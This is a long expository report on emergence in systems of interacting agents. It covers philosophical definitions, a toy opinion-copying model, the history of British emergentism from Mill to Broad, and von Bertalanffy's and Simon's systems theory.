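# Emergence in systems of interacting agents: definitions, symmetry breaking, and the dispute over clear examples

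## What is claimed when behaviour is called emergent

Emergence is the appearance, in a system of interacting parts, of properties, patterns or laws that the parts do not have. Common examples include the wetness of water, traffic jams and, more contentiously, consciousness. Philosophers have discussed the idea since the nineteenth century, and physicists, biologists and computer scientists now use the word too, but not all in the same sense. Kim (2006), a philosopher, complained that scientists and science writers use the term with little regard for whether it has a shared meaning. *Emergent Properties*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general notion two conditions: an emergent thing depends on the parts, and it is also in some way autonomous from them. Most of the difficulty concerns the second condition.

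### A group of copying agents

In this report, an agent is a part of a system that changes its own state in response to its surroundings. An ant, a driver and a computer program can all be agents. Two agents interact when the state of one affects what the other does next.

A small model makes the rest easier to follow. Take N agents, each of which holds one of two opinions, written +1 and −1. At each step chance picks one agent, and that agent chooses its opinion afresh in the light of the group's average opinion

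m = (N₊ − N₋) / N,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents on each side. The agent chooses +1 with probability

P = ½ [1 + tanh(b·m)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1, so P runs from 0 to 1. The number b is the copying strength. If b is zero, the agent picks +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of the group. If b is very large, the agent nearly always joins the majority. With fifty agents split 30 to 20 in favour of +1, m is 0.2, and at b = 2 the chosen agent picks +1 with a probability of about 0.69.

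The rule comes from the physics of magnets, but it also describes some real agents. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, put language models in groups of fifty, showed the chosen model a list of the others' opinions and asked it to pick between two options, with no reason to prefer either. The curve fitted all of the ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the exercise with nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions on real topics. They had to add a term for each model's own leaning, and the curve then fitted almost every combination of model and opinion pair. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) places such work in an older line of models that includes the voter model, in which agents copy one another's opinions.

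The fifty agents can be described at two levels. A full list of every agent's opinion is one level of description, and there are about 10¹⁵ possible lists. The other gives only m, which has 51 possible values. Going from the list to m is a coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description of the parts with a shorter one that treats many detailed states as the same. For example, m = 0.2 covers about 47 trillion different lists. A quantity like m, which describes the whole group, is a collective variable. No single agent has an opinion of 0.2, since each agent's opinion is either +1 or −1.

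In this model, coarse-graining loses no information that would help predict m, because all lists with the same m give the same chances for its next value. In a flock or a street, what happens next usually also depends on who is next to whom.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls the behaviour of this group emergent may be claiming that the pattern is new (the parts lack it), that it was unexpected, that nobody can derive it from the parts, or that it acts back on the parts. People often fail to distinguish these claims, and much of the dispute over emergence is about which of them has a clear example. The physicist Joseph McCauley denies that there is a clear example of emergent dynamics, meaning a law of change for collective variables that is new relative to the laws of the parts.

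Novelty can hold without the other three. When b is zero, every agent tosses a coin. The group's average opinion, m, still takes values such as 0.2 that no agent can have. But nothing about it is surprising. It hovers around zero, at a typical distance of 1/√50, or about 0.14. That figure follows from elementary probability, with no need to run the model. And m has no effect on any agent, because no agent responds to it.

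Many writers nonetheless define emergence as novelty. McKenzie (2025), a physicist, does so in the survey *Emergence*, with examples such as gold, which is shiny although a gold atom is not. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls such properties nominally emergent. His example shows that a nominally emergent property can be easy to deduce from the parts. A point has no shape, so being a circle is a nominally emergent property of a set of points, but anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can conclude at once that they form a circle.

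Huneman (2008) takes the complaint further in *Emergence Made Ontological?*. If emergence means a property of the whole that the parts lack, then a great many ordinary properties are emergent, since wholes nearly always differ from their parts in properties such as volume and colour. The philosopher William Wimsatt had tried to tighten the definition by setting tests for a merely additive property. It must survive swapping parts, adding or removing them, and taking the system apart and reassembling it, and it must not involve cooperation or inhibition between the parts. A property is emergent to the degree that it fails these tests. Huneman replies that hardly anything except mass passes them all, so the word would cover nearly everything else. Chalmers (2002) makes the same objection in *Varieties of Emergence* with file cabinets and decks of cards, which have plenty of properties that no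 drawer or card has.

Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence*, a classification written for systems of many agents, gives a stricter version of the novelty claim, under which an average is not emergent merely because it is an average. An average salary fails this test because each person already has a salary, while pressure passes because a single molecule has none. By this standard m is a doubtful case, because it averages something that every agent has. Agreement is a better candidate, since it takes at least two agents. The stricter test excludes average salaries, but it does not resolve the cases of the circle and the deck of cards.

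### Surprise, and what one can derive

For Chalmers, a phenomenon is weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. But expectations vary with the observer. A physicist who knows magnets will expect agents that strongly copy one another to line up on one side, while a newcomer watching the same agents may expect a lasting split. In an older note that he appended to the paper, Chalmers accepted this and called emergence a psychological property. Surprise may be a good reason to look at a system more closely, but it is poor evidence about what kind of system it is.

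Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, had already given the same phrase a different and more exact meaning, though Fromm treats the two usages as one. Bedau starts with a system whose parts have states that change according to a rule. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. The external conditions include the starting state and, where the rule involves chance, the outcome of every chance event.

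Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Under a different rule, a dead cell comes alive as soon as any neighbour is alive, and never dies again. One can see without running this system that each living cell becomes the centre of a steadily growing square, so Bedau counts nothing in it as weakly emergent.

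Whether a property is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found or how fast they can calculate. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. Weak emergence is therefore a fact about the system, but it is hard to prove in any given case, because failing to find a short cut does not show that none exists. Bedau also admits that derivability comes in degrees, so the line between emergent and ordinary properties is not sharp.

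The definition covers only part of what the copying agents do. Even with every random draw supplied in advance, there seems to be no quicker way to get the exact path of m through one run than to apply the rule draw by draw. But a single short equation from the theory of magnets gives the values near which m settles. So the group's drift into agreement, the feature an onlooker would most likely call emergent, does not need simulation.

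Huneman builds his own proposal on Bedau's. He argues that it is primarily processes that are emergent, and that a process is emergent when its simulation is incompressible, meaning that no short cut leads to its later states. To show that this does not depend on our abilities, he borrows a mathematical result by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. In their model, every automaton in a set receives the same signal at each step, and a global rule computes the signal from the number of automata in each state, much as m sums up the copying agents. If the rule names no particular state, one can predict the distant future quickly. If it does, prediction can be PSPACE-complete, and mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that no fast general method exists for problems of this class. The result is a good answer to the charge that incompressibility is only ignorance, but it concerns whole families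 of starting states and does not rule out a short cut for some particular run.

The proposal does exclude trivial cases. Huneman imagines a row of cells that alternate between 1 and 0, under a rule that makes every cell flip at each step. The row has a pattern that no single cell has. But one can work out the row at step n just from whether n is odd or even, so the process is compressible and not emergent. The same alternating pattern would count as emergent if an incompressible process produced it, and Huneman cites a simulation of local norms in which he thinks this happens.

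Joshua Epstein, who builds agent-based models of societies, objects to the claim that no description of the individual bee explains the hive. He argues that a proper description of a bee includes how it interacts with other bees, and that once the modeller gets this right, the hive follows. On this view, either nothing is emergent or every outcome of every model is. Huneman replies that "follows" has two meanings. Every outcome follows from the agents' rules in the sense that running the rules produces it, but only some outcomes follow in the sense that one can calculate a later state of the whole from an earlier one without running the rules. The reply seems right as far as it goes, though it gives up any suggestion that the hive is more than bees and their interactions.

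Incompressibility is also too broad a criterion, because a process can be impossible to shorten and still produce only a random string, which is hardly what people mean by an emergent pattern. Huneman needs further tools, from the physicist James Crutchfield's work on computation, to separate structured outcomes from random ones.

### Strong emergence and action on the parts

Strong emergence is the more radical claim. In a 2006 chapter, *Strong and weak emergence*, Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Simulation would not reveal them either. If such phenomena exist, physics needs additional fundamental laws to connect them to their physical basis. The copying agents are not an example, since the rule and the random draws fix every opinion and therefore fix m.

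Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could still not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems coherent. Bedau allows that consciousness resists lower-level explanation, but says this might only reflect our ignorance. He objects more broadly that strong emergence plays no role in science, and noted in 1997 that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, by then about twenty-five years old.

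Philosophers often tie strong emergence to downward causation, the action of a whole on its own parts; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts irreducibility and downward causation under one heading. But irreducibility can occur without downward causation. Chalmers describes the possibility that consciousness cannot be derived from physical facts and yet has no effect on anything physical.

In a milder form, action of the whole on its parts is common. Suppose b is 2 and forty-five of the fifty agents hold +1, so that m is 0.8. If one of the five dissenters is now picked at random, it will switch with a probability of about 0.96. We can say that the group pulled it over, but that pull is the combined effect of the group's members, since the list of fifty opinions gives the same probability without m. In the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, the language models saw only such a list,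 and the researchers worked out the average. Bedau similarly says that a traffic jam that slows a car is a real cause and consists of other cars. He adds, reasonably, that the jam explains something a list of cars does not, since everyone would still have been late with different cars on the road.

### Self-organisation

Writers often use "emergent" and "self-organised" interchangeably. Self-organisation concerns how an order comes about: the parts produce it through their interactions, without a leader or outside designer. Emergence concerns how the resulting order relates to the parts. A clock keeps time and none of its gears does, so it has a new property of the kind the novelty claim describes, but it is not self-organised, because a clockmaker put it together. McKenzie similarly concedes that literature needs an author, although its genres have no counterpart at the level of letters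 and words.

In the reverse case, the fifty agents start at 30 to 20, and the copying strength is so large that every chosen agent joins the majority. They reach full agreement without a leader once each of the twenty dissenters has been chosen at random. This is self-organisation, but anyone can work out the result in advance. If a broadcaster had instead told all fifty to say +1, m would have the same final value without any self-organisation.

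## Mill's heteropathic laws and the British emergentists

The idea that some wholes obey laws of their own is older than the word "emergence". John Stuart Mill usually gets the credit for first stating it systematically, in "Of the Composition of Causes", a short chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843). Over the next eighty years, George Henry Lewes, Samuel Alexander, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and C. D. Broad turned Mill's remarks into a theory of how matter, life and mind are related. Philosophers now call these writers the British emergentists, and their favourite example was the chemical compound.

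### Mill on joint causes

Mill wanted to know when we can predict the joint effect of several causes from what each of them does alone. In mechanics we usually can. Suppose one force would carry a body 4 metres north in a given time, and another would carry it 3 metres east. If both act together, the body travels exactly as far in each direction as the separate forces would have taken it. Writing each displacement as a pair of numbers, east first and north second,

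d = d₁ + d₂ = (0, 4) + (3, 0) = (3, 4),

which puts the body 5 metres from its starting point. It would have reached the same place if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill gave the name Composition of Causes to the principle at work wherever the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects.

The sum of several effects can look quite unlike any of them. If a stream runs into a reservoir while a drain empties it at the same rate, the water level does not change. Mill argues that both causes still have their full effect, since the drain removes as much water as the stream brings in.

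Mill thought chemistry was different. Hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water, which shows no trace of the properties of either gas. The taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead, and some pairs of liquids turn solid at once when mixed in the right proportions. In such cases the causes stop following their separate laws, and their joint effect is not the sum of the effects each would have alone. Mill called the laws that then apply heteropathic, meaning that they are "not compounded of the laws of the separate agencies".

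Mill thought that such effects still followed laws. The same substances combined in the same way always give the same product, so there is a law to discover, even if chemists have to discover it by experiment. Some laws of the ingredients also continue to hold, since a compound weighs exactly as much as its elements did. Heteropathic laws can also combine with one another in the ordinary additive way. Mill therefore expected physiologists to deduce the complicated facts of life from a few comparatively simple laws of life, although he was certain nobody would ever deduce those laws from the laws of the ingredients.

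Mill was more hopeful about chemistry. John Dalton had found that elements combine in definite proportions, and Claude Berthollet had found that two soluble salts decompose each other whenever the exchange can produce an insoluble compound. Mill took these findings as a sign that heteropathic laws might arise from the separate laws according to some fixed principle. If chemists discovered enough such principles, chemistry could become a deductive science like mechanics.

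This concession separates effects that are not sums from effects that cannot be deduced, which Mill's contrast between mechanics and chemistry conflates. The copying agents of the previous section show the difference. At a copying strength of 2, a group split 25 to 25 gives the chosen agent a 0.50 chance of picking +1. If ten agents switch to +1, the chance rises to 0.83, and if ten more switch, it rises only to 0.96. The second ten add much less than the first, so the joint effect is not a sum. By the letter of Mill's definition, the agents therefore obey a heteropathic law, even though anyone with the formula can deduce the effect.

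### Lewes, Alexander and Lloyd Morgan

Lewes supplied the terms in 1875, in *Problems of Life and Mind*. He called an effect a resultant when we can trace how each component contributed to it, and an emergent when we cannot. Jeffrey Goldstein quotes the passage in *Emergence Then and Now*, an introduction to a reprinted paper by one of the movement's critics. In it, Lewes grants that every effect is the resultant of its components, but says we cannot follow the steps that lead to an emergent. This is weaker than Mill's claim about life, because somebody might later learn to follow the steps.

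Alexander applied emergence to the whole of nature in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920). He held that matter emerges from pure motions in space and time, life from some material systems, and mind from some living systems. At the top of the series is a quality he called deity. Each new quality depends on the level below it, but Alexander held that its appearance there has no explanation and that we can only accept it "with natural piety".

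Lloyd Morgan, a psychologist and biologist, adopted Lewes's terms "resultant" and "emergent" and Alexander's attitude of "natural piety". In *Emergent Evolution*, Lloyd Morgan (1923) illustrated the terms with carbon and sulphur, which combine to form carbon bisulphide. The compound's weight is a resultant, which a chemist could have predicted before anyone had made the compound. Some of its other properties are emergents, which he claimed nobody could have predicted. Hodgson's *The Concept of Emergence in Social Science* quotes a later, more general formula from Lloyd Morgan: when items o, p and q enter into an organisation R, the whole R(o p q) has some properties that one could not deduce from prior knowledge of o, p and q taken separately.

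Lloyd Morgan anticipated the objection that we learn about every property from experience, including the additive ones, so this gives no reason to single out the emergents. He answered by imagining three levels of events, A, B and C, where C involves a kind of relation that does not occur at B. An observer who had lived only at level B could not predict what happens at C, because the relations did not yet exist. This answer is not convincing, because the fact that an arrangement is new does not show that its behaviour is impossible to deduce. Before anyone built a clock, a person who understood springs and wheels could have worked out what one would do.

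Lloyd Morgan was clearer about what emergence excludes. Vitalists explained life by an entelechy, a non-material agent that enters the organism and directs it. Lloyd Morgan rejected any such addition, but he also thought that once life is present, the physical events in a body run differently than they would have without it. On this view the new level affects the parts it depends on, so emergence is a claim about the course of physical events and not only about the limits of prediction. How well he fits the modern picture of emergentism is disputed. *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism* (Hilbert and Sartenaer, 2026) challenges the common assumption that today's standard version is faithful to the early doctrine.

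### Broad's test

Broad (1925) gave the doctrine its most exact form in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*. He compared three ways to explain differences in behaviour, such as those between living and lifeless bodies. Vitalists appeal to a special component, an entelechy. Mechanists hold that the behaviour follows from the ordinary components, their arrangement and the laws they obey elsewhere. Emergentists agree with the mechanists that there is no special component and that the components and their arrangement completely determine the behaviour, but they deny that anyone could deduce it.

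Suppose that parts A, B and C stand in a relation R, forming the whole R(A, B, C). Broad calls a characteristic property of such wholes emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other forms.

Broad used the example of two taps to explain why he included the words about other wholes. Even if we know how much water each tap delivers in a minute when it runs alone, we cannot conclude that both together deliver the sum. If they share a pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. If one is hot and the other cold, the volume may change when the water mixes. To predict the total, we need to know both how the parts behave separately and what law governs how their contributions combine.

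Physicists learned that Mill's forces add as vectors by watching bodies under several forces at once, and they could not have learned it by studying one force at a time. If the test for emergence allowed only knowledge of isolated parts, every whole would be emergent, including a body pushed in two directions. Broad therefore let the mechanist use any law of composition that people have learned from other wholes. With such laws, someone who had never seen a clock could predict how one behaves from a description of its construction.

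Silver chloride seemed different, because no general law then known connected the properties of compounds with those of their elements. Chemists could not infer its properties from other compounds of silver or of chlorine either. They had to examine silver chloride itself, and what they learned applied only to further samples of it. Broad called the law that connects silver chloride with its elements "unique and ultimate", meaning that it is not a special case of a more general law.

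He called laws of this type trans-ordinal, because they connect one order of things with the next order up. An intra-ordinal law connects properties within a single order. He divided the properties of a living body into three kinds. The power of reproduction might be an ultimate characteristic of living things, which only a trans-ordinal law connects with their chemistry. Many facts about the beating of the heart are also peculiar to living things, but one could perhaps deduce them from the body's structure and laws already known from lifeless matter. Mass belongs to living and lifeless things alike. He saw nothing mysterious in a trans-ordinal law. Scientists can discover one only after an instance of the higher order appears, but they can then use it to predict and control things, as they use any other law.

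Broad meant "even in theory" seriously, and imagined a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can predict what silver chloride is like without ever meeting a sample, but if it is emergent, he can do so no better than we can. Chalmers later called this kind of emergence "strong emergence".

Broad did not claim to have a conclusive example of emergence among physical processes. He said it was always possible that a law of chemistry or life seemed emergent only because we did not know the microscopic structure or our mathematics was poor. He made an exception for sensory qualities. Even in a mechanistic world, the archangel could not work out how ammonia smells, though he could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen form a gas that dissolves readily in water, and what this gas does to the lining of the nose.

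### The chemical bond

In 1927, two years after Broad's book, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new quantum mechanics to the hydrogen molecule, two hydrogen atoms joined by a bond. They started from two nuclei, two electrons, the electrical forces between them and the general equation of quantum mechanics, none of which was specific to molecules.

The calculation gives the energy of the whole system for each distance between the two nuclei. If the energy falls as the atoms approach and rises again when they come very close, they will tend to settle at the distance where it is lowest, and that is a chemical bond. The crucial step concerns the electrons, which are indistinguishable. One cannot simply assign electron 1 to atom a and electron 2 to atom b. One has to add the swapped arrangement:

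ψ = a(1)b(2) + a(2)b(1).

Here ψ is the function that describes the pair of electrons, and a(1) describes electron 1 when it belongs to atom a. The energy of this combined state contains a term that neither arrangement has alone, and this term accounts for most of the bond. Subtracting the arrangements instead of adding them corresponds to electrons with parallel spins. The energy then has no such minimum, and the atoms repel each other.

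The bond still satisfies Mill's definition of a heteropathic effect, because the energy of the molecule is not the sum of the energies of two separate atoms. But it fails Broad's test, since physicists deduced it from laws they had learned from other systems.

Hydrogen is the simplest molecule, and nobody had deduced the properties of silver chloride, but Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought the difference was only one of difficulty. *Emergence logical functional and dynamical* quotes his remark that the laws needed for the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the trouble lay in equations too complicated to solve. The properties of most compounds had still not been deduced, but complicated equations would not stop Broad's archangel. If Dirac was right, chemical compounds may at most be emergent in Bedau's weak sense, where one needs a long calculation,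 and the emergentists had lost their best physical example. The calculation has no bearing on the smell of ammonia, which raises the same problem as Chalmers's argument about the colour-blind scientist.

### Pepper's dilemma

Some critics thought emergentism faced a problem regardless of what chemists found. In 1926 the American philosopher Stephen Pepper argued that any new variable introduced to describe an emergent level is either superfluous or has no effect. Goldstein sets out the steps of Pepper's argument.

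Suppose that physicists describe a piece of matter by two variables, q and r. An emergentist may say that q and r are related in a new way at the higher level. Pepper replied that this only modifies the relation they already had, and so is a more complicated law of the lower level. Or the emergentist may introduce a new variable, s, to describe life. If s depends on q and r, we can write s = g(q, r) and replace s with g(q, r). The supposed law of life then becomes a law about q and r, and s belongs to the lower level. If s does not depend on q and r, then in Pepper's view it is an epiphenomenon, a by-product that has no effect on them.

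Goldstein objects that Pepper begs the question by assuming that rearranging old things cannot produce anything new. That may be a fair description of Pepper's temperament, but it does not address the substitution, which is valid whether or not novelty is possible.

Broad's distinction between determining and deducing provides a better reply. That s depends on q and r does not show that the function g could be deduced from the laws of lifeless matter, since g may itself be a trans-ordinal law. Similarly, q and r might obey one law in a stone and a different one in a living body. Pepper can write the second law without s, but this does not make it a consequence of the first. Lloyd Morgan, who believed that physical events run differently in the presence of life, could accept this rewriting and still claim novelty.

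On this reply, the parts follow different laws in certain wholes, so physicists should find electrons or molecules there departing from the behaviour expected from the general laws. An emergentist who answers Pepper this way needs evidence of such departures. Chemical bonding seemed to be such evidence until 1927. The alternative is to accept that s is only a convenient summary of q and r, as Bedau does with his traffic jam, and to give up strong emergence.

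### Emergent relative to a theory

Another objection concerns the word "deduce". Every deduction needs premises, and premises change as science does. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, concluded that a property is emergent only relative to a theory. On this view, anyone who calls a property emergent needs to say which theory they mean.

In 1952 the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the example of specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given amount of a substance by one degree. Classical theories of moving particles could not account for the specific heats of solids, but quantum theory could. The solids themselves had not changed, but as Nagel put it, their thermal properties are sums of the properties of their parts relative to quantum theory and not relative to the classical theories.

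Broad can answer that his definition refers to the most complete knowledge possible, and that the archangel's knowledge is not limited to the physics of 1925. On this reading, the specific heats of solids were never emergent, and physicists who thought otherwise would have been mistaken. Whether a law is ultimate is a fact about the world, even though we have to judge it by our current theories.

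But as Broad noticed, it is unclear what "complete knowledge" of the parts includes. One property of silver is that it combines with chlorine to form a substance with all the characteristics of silver chloride. If this property counts, anyone who knew every property of silver could deduce everything about silver chloride, and nothing would be emergent. We can avoid this by counting only the properties that the elements show when they are not reacting with each other. Broad thought that the choice between these ways of speaking made no practical difference, but the result of his test depends on which facts about the parts we count.

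A copying agent on its own, with no group opinion to respond to, picks +1 half of the time, whatever its copying strength. We therefore couldn't learn from watching solitary agents that fifty of them drift into agreement. If we also watch groups of five, we can measure how strongly the agents follow the majority, put the result into the formula and deduce what fifty will do. The drift is emergent relative to facts about solitary agents but not relative to facts about small groups, so calling it emergent is a definite claim only if we say which facts we mean.

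Hempel and Oppenheim's objection is therefore strongest as a point about evidence. Even if some laws are ultimate, we cannot tell from a failed deduction whether we have found one or merely lack a theory. The history of the specific heats is a reason to suspect that we lack a theory.

### Why the doctrine lost favour

The most influential account of how the movement ended is Brian McLaughlin's *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992). It traces the tradition from Mill to Broad and interprets it as a belief in configurational forces, which appear only when matter has a certain arrangement and which no combination of the basic forces of physics produces. McLaughlin considered this belief philosophically coherent but thought physicists had shown it to be false. In his words, "advances in science, not philosophical criticism, led to the fall". Broad's book, the last major work of the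 school, came out in 1925, just before quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonding.

Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, think this gets the history wrong, because philosophers attacked the doctrine from the beginning. A reviewer of Lloyd Morgan had complained of incoherence by 1924, and Pepper posed his dilemma in 1926. Other critics noticed that the examples were either far too common or suspiciously rare. The philosopher Alexander Bain, for instance, had stressed that a triple dose of medicine does not cure a patient three times as fast, and by that standard emergence is everywhere. Worst of all, in their view, was natural piety, the acceptance of properties without explanation. Logical empiricists had no patience with it, since they wanted philosophy to be scientific and the sciences to be unified.

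They also searched the literature of the period and found nobody who treated quantum mechanics as a serious problem for emergentism, but several who treated it as support. In 1926 the entomologist William Wheeler listed quantum theory among the signs that scientists were coming to recognise emergence. In 1931 Jan Smuts told the British Association that the quantum and life both behave as wholes. Niels Bohr, whose model of the atom McLaughlin cites, wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. As late as 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl, one of the two authors McLaughlin names in his support, regarded the reduction of biology to quantum physics as a risky guess.

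This is good evidence against McLaughlin's account of what people thought at the time, but weaker evidence about what did cause the decline. Hilbert and Sartenaer observe that emergentism came back in the 1960s and 1970s, just as logical empiricism was fading, but like McLaughlin's, their argument rests on timing. Hodgson independently blames the rise of positivism, which made speculation about the nature of reality unpopular between the wars. But *The status of emergence*, an introduction to a 1942 paper by the philosopher Paul Henle, notes that Henle still described the idea as generally accepted. If he was right, the doctrine had not collapsed by then, for either reason.

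Broad insisted that we learn how forces combine only from experience. He set silver chloride apart because its law seemed to cover only silver chloride. Hilbert and Sartenaer also report, and agree with, an early criticism that misreads him by claiming he thought the laws of motion could be known without experience but the laws of chemistry could not.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their authors suggest. Pepper's argument left emergentists needing examples of wholes whose parts break the general laws, and quantum mechanics removed the most promising ones. A philosopher in 1935 who had never read Heitler and London could have dropped the doctrine because of Pepper's argument, but would still have been relying on a claim about chemistry that their calculation supported. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute McLaughlin's account of how people came to reject the doctrine, but not his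 verdict that it is false. Not everyone rejected it. A related view survived among biologists under the name of organicism, and one of them, Ludwig von Bertalanffy, went on to found general systems theory.

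## Wholes and levels in general systems theory

Von Bertalanffy began publishing in Vienna in the 1920s, while biologists were still arguing over mechanism and vitalism. As Lewis (2015) recounts in *Systems, Structural Properties, and Levels of Organisation*, he thought the mechanists ignored how the parts of an organism affect one another, and that the vitalists had given up on scientific explanation. He instead treated emergence as a matter of relations between parts. He set out this view in *An Outline of General System Theory* (1950) and again in *General System Theory* (1968), in a chapter condensed from his papers of the 1940s. He meant the theory to cover any set of interacting elements, whether molecules, cells or people.

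### Summative and constitutive characteristics

A summative characteristic is one that a part has to the same degree inside a complex and outside it. We can find its value for the whole by measuring the parts separately and adding up the results, as with weight. A constitutive characteristic depends on the relations within the complex. Molecules of ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, each contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but the atoms are arranged differently, and at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas.

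According to von Bertalanffy, "the whole is more than the sum of its parts" means only that we cannot explain a whole's constitutive characteristics from its parts in isolation. Compared with the isolated parts, these characteristics are new, or emergent. But if we know both the parts and the relations between them, we can derive the whole's behavior. He called this trivial from the standpoint of physics, but thought it had come to seem mysterious in biology and psychology because researchers there had split everything into independent causal chains and left out the relations.

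Bertrand Russell thought the relations between parts mattered less than von Bertalanffy did. In 1948 he argued that we can understand an eye on its own if we know its internal chemistry, the light coming in and the nerve impulses going out. Von Bertalanffy granted that a heart beats in much the same way outside the body, but said that in growth, metabolism and embryonic development the parts always behave differently in isolation. They disagreed about how strongly the parts interact, which may well differ from one organ to another.

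### The coupled equations

Von Bertalanffy described a system by n quantities, Q₁ to Qₙ, such as the numbers of animals of n species in a lake. In general, the rate at which each quantity changes depends on all of them:

dQ₁/dt = f₁(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

dQ₂/dt = f₂(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

and so on up to Qₙ. A change in any one quantity then affects the others, and the system behaves as a whole. In a special case the other quantities drop out of each equation:

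dQᵢ/dt = fᵢ(Qᵢ) for every i.

We can now solve each equation by itself, and the change in the whole is the sum of the changes in the parts. This is true of the copying agents when the copying strength is zero.

A system of two quantities is enough to show what the links add. Let x and y be the distances of two quantities from the values at which they would stop changing, and suppose that

dx/dt = −x − 2y

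dy/dt = −y + 2x.

Without the terms −2y and +2x, each quantity would shrink steadily towards zero and never cross it. With them, if x starts at 1 and y at 0, the solution is x = e⁻ᵗ cos 2t and y = e⁻ᵗ sin 2t, so both quantities oscillate around zero as they shrink. The oscillation is a constitutive characteristic, since neither quantity oscillates alone, but deriving it takes a few lines of algebra.

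The links can also weaken with time, so that a whole turns into a set of independent parts. Von Bertalanffy called this progressive segregation and found it in embryos. Half of an early sea urchin embryo can grow into a complete animal, but later each region develops only into its own organ. As the parts become more specialised, the system becomes less able to make up for damage.

The biologist Hans Driesch had taken the sea urchins as evidence for vitalism, because he thought no physical process could reach the same end from such different beginnings. Von Bertalanffy replied that this is normal in open systems, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings. In his equation for the growth of an animal of length L,

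dL/dt = E − kL,

E stands for the building up of the body and k for its breaking down. Growth stops when L = E/k, whatever the length was at the start. The animal's growth at any moment depends only on E, k and its present length, though it may seem to aim at its final length. This answers Driesch's claim that physics rules out such behaviour. It does not explain how half an embryo makes a whole sea urchin, and von Bertalanffy admitted that nobody could yet trace that process in detail.

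### Simon's nearly independent parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon proposed that systems as different as cells and societies share one feature, hierarchy, though he was skeptical that such different systems would have important features in common. A hierarchy, in his sense, is a system made up of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, whether or not anyone is in charge. Cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and in most societies families form villages or tribes.

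Simon's view of wholes was close to von Bertalanffy's, but he put more emphasis on the difficulty of inferring their properties. In a complex system, this is hard even when we know the parts and the laws of their interaction, so someone who believes in reduction in principle may have to be a holist in practice. *Simon on complexity* (2013) quotes a later statement, from 1996, in which he accepted emergence in this weak sense and recommended "nearly independent theories for each successive level of complexity", along with further theories to connect the levels. Simon's sense is looser than Bedau's weak emergence, which excludes properties that can be derived by a short cut, even if the derivation is very hard.

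Separate theories work, in Simon's account, because many hierarchies are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within a subsystem are much stronger than interactions between subsystems. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i, then

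dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ),

where Σⱼ means a sum over all the other cubicles. The number rᵢⱼ is large if cubicles i and j share a partition, small if a wall between rooms separates them, and zero if they do not touch. These are von Bertalanffy's coupled equations with some of the links very weak.

Suppose two rooms each contain two equal cubicles. The cubicles start at 24 and 20 degrees in one room, and at 14 and 10 in the other. After a few hours, the rooms will be at about 22 and 12 degrees throughout, each having got there almost independently of the other. After several days, the whole building will be at 17 degrees. During this slower phase, one thermometer per room is enough, because each room is affected only by the average temperature of the other. Near-decomposability therefore justifies a coarse-graining from four temperatures to two. The two room temperatures follow a simple law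 of their own, but we can derive it from the cubicles, and it does not hold in the first few hours.

Simon thought that departments in an organisation work like rooms, since most people deal mainly with a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues. Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, considers this a little optimistic, because connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict and cannot be assumed to be unimportant. The copying agents have no rooms, yet the average opinion m summarises them without loss. Weak links between groups are therefore only one reason why a short description can work.

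### The two watchmakers

Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why hierarchies are common. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies, but when he is interrupted, he loses only the one he is working on.

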